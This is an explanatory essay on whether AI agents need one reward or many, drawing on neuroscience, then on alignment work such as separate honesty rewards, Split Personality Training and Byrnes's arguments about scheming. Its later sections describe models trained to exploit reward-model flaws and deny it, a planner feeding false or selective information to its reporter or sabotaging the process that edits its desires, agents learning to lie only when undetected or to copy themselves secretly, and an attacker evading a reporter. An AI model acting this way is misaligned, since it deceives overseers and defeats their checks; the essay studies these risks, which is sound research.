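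The fly can therefore send different teaching signals to different places, but its 20 types of neuron don't amount to 20 rewards. Aso and Rubin (2016), in *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, used light to activate one type at a time while flies smelled an odour. The resulting memories differed in how much training they needed, how fast they faded and how easily new ones could replace them. A single type could create an unpleasant memory, weaken one or create a pleasant one, depending on when it fired relative to the odour. So some of the variety is in how the fly learns, not in what it is trying to achieve. All the compartments also belong to one centre for associative learning, which makes them very different from separate modules for vision, movement and planning.

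Dopamine signals vary in mammals too. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* cites reports of dopamine neurons that respond to novelty, threat or movement. *Reward Bases* offers what it calls preliminary support for the idea that some dopamine neurons track one type of reward more than another.

Dopamine also signals errors in predictions that don't involve reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in rats that first learned which neutral cues went together and later learned which cues predicted a reward. Dopamine tracked the rats' prediction errors in both stages. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) likewise describe a dopamine signal that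 drives learning without representing value. These results support Byrnes's claim that the brain learns from more than reward.

Some of the variety has a simpler explanation. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* discusses a model in which every dopamine neuron calculates the same kind of reward prediction error, but from different inputs. In such a model, the neurons' signals can differ even if they all use the same reward.

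It is well established that different parts of an animal's brain receive different dopamine signals, and the finch's song circuit is a good example of a part with its own teaching signal. No one has shown that most brain areas have their own objectives, or that these objectives follow a schedule as the animal grows up. Even if both claims are true, engineers may not have to copy evolution's solution.

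### Who would write the signals

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design in which engineers choose the reward signals. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module scores those results. An actor then looks for the actions with the best scores. The design also includes a short-term memory and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to the current task. The designers fix part of the cost module, which works a little like pain or hunger, and another part learns to predict the fixed part's future scores.

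The world model in LeCun's design learns by prediction, mostly from observation, because he considers trial and error with a reward far too inefficient to teach an agent most of what it needs to know. So the design has six modules but only one cost to guide behaviour. LeCun's paper doesn't test the complete system.

Jeff Clune doubts that engineers could finish a project of this kind by hand. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he describes the usual approach to AI as looking for building blocks one at a time, in the hope that someone will later put them together. He expects putting them together to be extremely difficult, because the blocks may interact in ways nobody planned. With ten training signals and five possible weights for each, designers would face 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations of weights alone. Trying them all at one training run per day would take about 27,000 years. Designers wouldn't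 need to try every combination, but the trial-and-error tuning of walking robots shows that even a handful of reward terms can cause trouble.

Clune would rather have a search design the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments. Evolution shows that such a search can succeed, but it took an enormous number of animals and hundreds of millions of years. Clune acknowledges that his approach would need a lot of computing power.

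*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) carries out part of this programme. Its agents learn a policy and several predictions, some of which have no meaning assigned in advance. A second network produces the learning targets for both, and the researchers adjust this network so that the agents it trains earn more reward. The resulting rule did better on Atari games than rules designed by people, and it also worked well in environments that the search had not used.

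Silver and Singh co-wrote the paper, and the result fits their view, because the reward was enough to determine which targets were useful. It also fits the view that agents learn best from many signals, since agents learned better from the discovered targets than from hand-written ones. But the search relied on many games, each with a reliable score, so it doesn't help a designer who has no good score for the whole kitchen. Eureka, which used GPT-4 to write the rewards, has the same limitation.

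### Text first, reward later

Language models are the most general AI systems so far, and neither side predicted well how engineers would build them. A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and then reinforcement learning trains it to give answers that people prefer or that pass automated checks.

The first stage, text prediction, is awkward for the thesis that reward is enough. Silver and colleagues argue that text prediction may not produce the full range of language skills, because people use language to achieve things in a changing world. They also argue that learning from a fixed dataset works mainly for problems that the data already largely solve. For example, a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. Even so, text prediction gave models some ability in translation, programming, arithmetic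 and many other areas without any reward.

DeepSeek started R1-Zero from a model that had already learned from text, and training with reward then greatly improved its mathematics. A model with random parameters would almost never receive a reward. If its vocabulary had 50,000 tokens and the right answer took three of them, it would produce that answer about once in 125 trillion attempts. Some of the apparent gain from reward may come from abilities the model already had, as with the Qwen model that improved when trained with random rewards.

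Language models pose a problem for the case for many signals too. Next-token prediction is one simple objective applied to the whole network, with no special signal for grammar, arithmetic or social understanding. If that case were right, these abilities should have been hard to get this way. The objective also trains all the parts together, so it avoids most of the difficulty that Clune expects from hand-built parts.

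Marblestone could answer that people wrote the text. If many internal signals train human brains, a model that imitates human writing gets the results of that training without needing the signals. Models are also trained on many thousands of times more words than a child hears, and Marblestone thinks evolution's specific cost functions may be one reason people learn from so much less. The kitchen robot has less suitable data than a chatbot because, although it can learn a lot about kitchens from text and video, nobody has recorded trillions of examples of the forces in a hand as it picks up a wet glass.

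## What separate rewards mean for alignment

An agent is aligned if it pursues what its designers intend. Separate rewards could help by limiting what each part of an agent has to gain from misbehaving, but parts with different rewards may also work against each other. Most of the debate concerns agents that nobody has built. The main exception is training a system's reports separately from its work, which researchers tested on language models in 2025 and 2026.

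### A separate reward for honest reports

Byrnes's *Reward Is Not Enough* describes an AI system trying to invent a better solar panel. One part of its network generates designs, and another chooses what to say to its supervisors. If one reward trains both parts and the system comes to care too much about the solar panel, it may choose its words to manipulate its supervisors. Byrnes would give the part that chooses words its own reward, based only on clear and honest communication.

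Suppose the kitchen robot breaks a glass, and the owner asks how the washing-up went. If the robot admits the breakage, it loses 5 points. If it says all went well, the owner finds out one time in five and takes off 10 points, so the robot loses an average of 2 points by lying. A single reward therefore favours the lie. Now suppose a separate reporter earns 1 point for each account that the owner doesn't find to be false. The reporter loses nothing for the broken glass, so it earns 1 point for telling the truth and an average of 0.8 for lying.

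Byrnes accepts that one reward would be enough if designers could use it to shape a system's motives exactly. For example, a system that wanted a better solar panel only as a way of helping people would also speak to them honestly. He doubts that designers will be that precise, and he expects the motives to be wrong early in training anyway, when the system is still learning that people exist. He admits he has no specific plan for the honesty reward.

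Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes a similar distinction about advice. An adviser optimised for good results has a reason to manipulate its client's decisions, while one optimised to describe what would follow from each option need not. But if the second adviser is scored on the accuracy of its forecast for the option the client picks, it can still gain by steering the client towards whichever option is easiest to predict.

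### Training a model to report on itself

The experiment closest to Byrnes's proposal comes from OpenAI. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained models in 2025 to write a confession after each answer, and kept the reward for honesty separate from the reward for the task. The confessions left out little of the models' misbehaviour. But the same parameters produced both the answer and the confession, so training one could still change the other.

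Dietz and colleagues separate reporting from the model's work more thoroughly. They add a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to a language model and leave it off while the model answers. They then switch it on and insert an instruction to review the answer. The adapted model writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail", and the program deletes the review before the conversation continues. The adapter therefore can't affect the model's work.

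They tested this on a version of the Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations. Those researchers had also trained it to deny exploiting them.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers it flagged | Clean answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
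| An ordinary Llama model reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The same model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

An ordinary Llama model flagged nearly half of these exploits, so Dietz and colleagues overstate the case when they say outsiders can't detect them from the answers alone. But the adapter found many more, and its reviews often named the invented flaws, which suggests it drew on knowledge the model had learned to hide. A second version of the adapter did equally well, although its training examples included nothing about reward hacking or closely related behaviour.

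The researchers trained each version only once and reported results for the best of two to four review instructions. They haven't tested the method on models that conceal other kinds of misbehaviour. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the reporter was very bad at spotting invented statistics unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false, which leaves the reporter with nothing to report. An automated attacker that targeted the reporter directly usually needed only about four attempts to get a harmful answer past it, although a small change to the instruction protected one of the two models tested.

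This reporter learned from example reviews written by another language model, not from a reward. Byrnes allows for this when he says the word-choosing part could be "built in a different way altogether".

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) also trains models on examples, using 770 that show a model admitting factual errors. The trained models then admitted to hidden objectives under questioning, even when their instructions told them to keep the objective secret and gave them a decoy to offer. The researchers had put each objective in the model's instructions, and such an objective is probably easier to report than a motive learned in training.

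### Seeing why a plan is valued

Separate rewards could also help designers understand the planner itself. A value function gives each plan a single number, which doesn't show why the plan seems good. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, from 2021, Byrnes proposes that the agent learn a separate value for each component of its reward and combine them only when it has to choose:

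$$V(\text{plan}) = \sum_k w_k\, V_k(\text{plan})$$

With every weight w equal to 1, the agent chooses as it would with a single reward. Suppose the kitchen robot has two plans for some dirty pans:

| Plan | Cleanliness | Owner's praise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the pans | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Hide them in the oven | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The designer can see that the robot hides the pans for praise. If she sets the weight on praise to zero, the robot immediately prefers washing them. The list of rewards that Vamplew and colleagues recommend has the same advantage, but Byrnes wants that advantage mainly for safety. He compares it to a car whose wheels respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel. He also suggests judging each plan by its lowest-scoring component, so that the robot acts only when every component favours the plan. Washing the pans would then score 2 and hiding them 0.

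The separate values show which reward the robot expects, but not how it will get that reward. If hiding the pans also fooled the cleanliness sensor, both plans would score 6 for cleanliness. Byrnes claims only that the method would help a little with interpretability.

Changing the weights also has drawbacks. The robot learned its cleanliness values while it was also seeking praise, so they may be wrong for a robot that no longer seeks it. Its old habits would also remain, though Byrnes expects the robot to find them unappealing whenever it considers them.

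He presented the proposal as brainstorming and did not test it. Commenters pointed out that an existing technique, successor features, already lets an agent adapt quickly when its rewards change.

### Services instead of one agent

Drexler would divide a general agent's work among separate systems. Each system provides a service, such as translating a text or predicting whether people would approve of a plan, within limits on time, scope and resources. Together the services could do anything the agent could, including developing new services, but no single service would need to pursue a goal of its own in the wider world.

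Drexler rejects the common objection that a large enough set of capable services would in effect be one agent. He argues that there is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one, even if each is rational. Services can compete or criticise each other's proposals, and a client can ask one service about another. A fixed function such as a translator can't negotiate, so it can't collude with other services.

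He also argues that stronger optimisation can make a service safer. For example, a bus will never set a speed record, because its designers don't pay for abilities it doesn't need. But optimisation has this effect only if the objective penalises resource use and side effects, which a local reward doesn't do automatically. If a vision module is rewarded only for accuracy, its reward doesn't fall when it wastes the arm's time.

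The labeller that trains on stored photographs is already a bounded service. The service that decides what the robot does next would be much harder to bound, because almost any fact could be relevant to its decisions, as Fodor argued about central thought. Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a general agent and that agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally. An early reply, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), calls his ideas important but questions many of his conclusions. The language-model agents that gamed their tests in 2025 and 2026 don't settle the matter, since each was a general model with a wide range of actions, not a set of bounded services.

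### Parts that work against each other

An honest reporter is a new obstacle for the planner. For example, if the planner loses 5 points whenever the owner hears about a broken glass, it could gain by feeding the reporter false information or getting the owner to switch the reporter off.

Byrnes acknowledges that parts with different rewards may try to trick or hack each other. He doesn't consider this a new kind of problem, because the line between the agent and the programs that monitor it is arbitrary. A planner that would deceive an internal reporter would also have reason to deceive an external inspector.

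Byrnes also argues that the parts can coexist without sharing a goal. He would enjoy having a copy of AlphaZero, even though its goal is to win at chess and his is world peace. He also wouldn't rewire his own eyesight to maximise pleasure, because he wants to see what is really there. Similarly, a planner that wanted its owner to be well informed would have a reason to protect an honest reporter. Byrnes points out, however, that he would want AlphaZero to share his goals if it were an arbitrarily powerful agent.

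The arrangement is therefore stable only if the planner endorses it, and Byrnes doesn't expect that by default. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, also from 2021, he describes a learning agent as a planner with desires and a simple "demon" that keeps editing those desires to match the reward. An agent usually has a reason to keep its current desires, because it is less likely to satisfy them if they change. Once the planner understands what the demon does, it has a reason to sabotage the demon, unless earlier edits have led it to approve of being edited. It would have the same reason to sabotage a reporter whose honesty leads to such edits.

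Byrnes calls the dangerous period partway through training the "Fraught Valley". Early in training, the planner isn't capable enough to undermine the other parts. Later, if training goes well, it understands and approves of how its designers built it. In between, it may be able to undermine them without yet having a reason not to.

Designers can try to shorten this interval from both ends. They can make the monitoring harder to corrupt, which delays when the planner can interfere. They can also try to instil good motives sooner, for example by teaching the planner about accepting correction before it learns much about itself. Byrnes doesn't think any monitoring would hold against a superintelligent opponent, and he calls the overall task "a terrifying awful mess". His account is an argument, and no experiment shows when the interval would begin or how long it would last.

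### A truthful reporter with a selective source

Even if the reporter never lies, the robot as a whole can mislead its owner. Suppose the robot washes ten glasses and breaks one, and the planner, which decides which facts reach the reporter, passes on only the nine successes. The reporter truthfully writes that nine glasses are clean and back in the cupboard, and the owner assumes that nothing went wrong.

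A good reporter could learn to distrust silence. Suppose a glass breaks on 10% of days, and the planner says "nothing broke" on every good day and nothing on bad days. If the owner counts the glasses now and then and corrects the reports, the reporter will learn that silence means a breakage. But the planner can also stay silent on half of the good days. The chance of a breakage, given silence, is then

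$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.45} \approx 0.18$$

The most that the reporter can honestly say is that there is an 18% chance that something broke, although the planner knows for certain.

The natural remedy is to let the reporter gather its own evidence, from a camera or from the planner's internal states. The reporter in *Split Personality Training* comes close to this, because it is the same network with a few extra parameters (an adapter) and doesn't depend on a summary from the main model. However, the most accurate versions process the answer again with the adapter switched on, so they don't read exactly the states that produced it. The versions that did read those states had an overall accuracy of 84.8% or 87.3%, compared with 96.0% when the answer was processed again.

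Dietz and colleagues also did not train the main model on the reporter's verdicts. If designers penalised a planner each time its reporter exposed a problem, training could favour planners whose internal states reveal less, much as Ned's brain learned not to recognise spiders. Designers could avoid this by using the reports only to decide whether to trust the robot, but then the reports couldn't help correct the planner.

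### Rewards for not being caught

Rewarding honesty also requires someone who can recognise dishonesty. Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that this is a problem for nearly all the rewards now in use. He calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Such a reward penalises lying only when the lie is caught, so he expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying.

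Suppose every lie brings 1 point, and a detected lie also costs 20.

| Policy | Average reward per lie |
|---|---|
| Lie at every chance, with 30% of lies detected | 1 − 6 = −5 |
| Lie only when the risk of detection is 1% | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

Honesty earns 0 points, which is more than constant lying earns but less than careful lying does. A penalty above 100 points would deter lies with a 1% risk of being caught, but the agent could then look for chances to lie with a 0.1% risk. Byrnes thinks this habit would grow until the agent behaved well under supervision while looking for a chance to do something much worse, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet to gain power.

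Designers could set traps that look like safe chances to misbehave, and penalise the agent when it falls for them. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doesn't think they would change what the agent wants. A prisoner caught and punished several times still wants to escape, but learns which escapes are likely to fail.

A post from Redwood Research argues more generally that training selects for any motive whose behaviour earns a high reward. If an agent never got away with a lie in training, "be honest" and "be honest when someone might check" would earn the same reward, so training couldn't favour either. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on some lies succeeding during training. He considers this inevitable, because no supervisor catches everything. He also doesn't expect the agent to end up with the simpler motive, since a program can already learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous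 except when they turn blue, and could learn a similar exception for undetected lies.

One commenter on the essay thought that Byrnes should say "this might happen" instead of calling such rewards doomed. The commenter argued that designers currently reward results over short periods, so seizing power would be rewarded only if it worked within that time, and that AI assistants supervising the agent need only be good enough that it can't exploit them systematically. Byrnes replied that people make plans that last longer than they have been alive, so short training periods may not keep plans short. He also stressed that he was claiming only that the agent would want to escape if it were sure of success, not that it would ever get the chance.

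The argument is about future systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning and can plan far ahead. Byrnes does not count current models' lies as examples, because those lies are too obvious.

The risk of misalignment from a local reward depends on how much the designer can check. If she knows the right label for every photograph, she can detect any error the labeller makes, and the labeller doesn't plan anyway. The risk is higher for the reporter because its judge can miss a lie. Its reward doesn't increase when it protects the planner, but it could still learn to write whatever its judge overrates, such as confident claims that are too vague to check. The risk is highest for the planner because it plans ahead and acts where nobody is looking, and splitting the reward doesn't change that.

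Byrnes hopes for rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking, and he believes human compassion works this way. In *Reward Function Design*, he suggests that a part of the brain that detects other people learns only while they are physically present. It keeps working when they are absent, so a person can still feel bad about harming someone far away who will never find out. Engineers might similarly train a detector of dishonest thoughts only on cases where they know the truth, then use it unchanged elsewhere.

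A commenter objected that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity as well. Byrnes partly agreed, noting that his pessimistic argument still applies to a reward for curiosity, even though that reward also depends on the agent's internal state.

### A field of reward function design

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes calls for researchers to study such problems systematically. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet the reward is a tiny piece of code with a huge effect on what an agent learns. If programmers swap AlphaZero's +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it learns to lose very effectively. He sees the same neglect in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from rewards much more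 than how it produces them. He proposes studying how the brain's rewards lead to compassion, at least sometimes, and looking for a reward that would make an artificial agent care about people.

Some readers disputed his evidence that the brain is a good model. He had contrasted a person who learns to drive in a week with the years and billions of dollars that self-driving cars have needed. They replied that the person had already spent years learning about the world, and that engineers designed roads and cars for human drivers, so the difference is weak evidence about rewards. Another reader thought the proposal should also cover language models, because researchers mostly examine how the few existing training methods work instead of comparing different rewards.

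One commenter claimed to have a satisfactory reward function already, based on aversion to risk. If w is what the agent gains and α (alpha) sets how cautious it is, its reward is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

This value never exceeds 1, however large the gain. A payment with αw = 2 is worth 0.86. If failure brings nothing, an attempt to seize power is worth at most its chance of success, so the agent would prefer the payment unless it thought that chance was above 86%. But the formula helps only if training gives the agent this attitude and the agent trusts people to pay. The commenter admits that some questions still need experiments.

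Byrnes raised a related difficulty in reply to other suggestions. People can describe a good motive in words, such as wanting humans to stay in control, but a reward function has to be code. Nobody knows how to write code that finds "humans" or "control" among the concepts an agent has learned for itself.

Another reader suggested searching for good rewards in simulations with many agents. Byrnes agreed that some settings, such as the relative strength of different drives, may need trial and error. But he thinks theory has to come first, because a search can't succeed unless at least some of the candidates would produce a good agent. He also warned that a reward that works in simulation may fail outside it. For example, an agent could learn compassion for other AI agents but remain indifferent to people.
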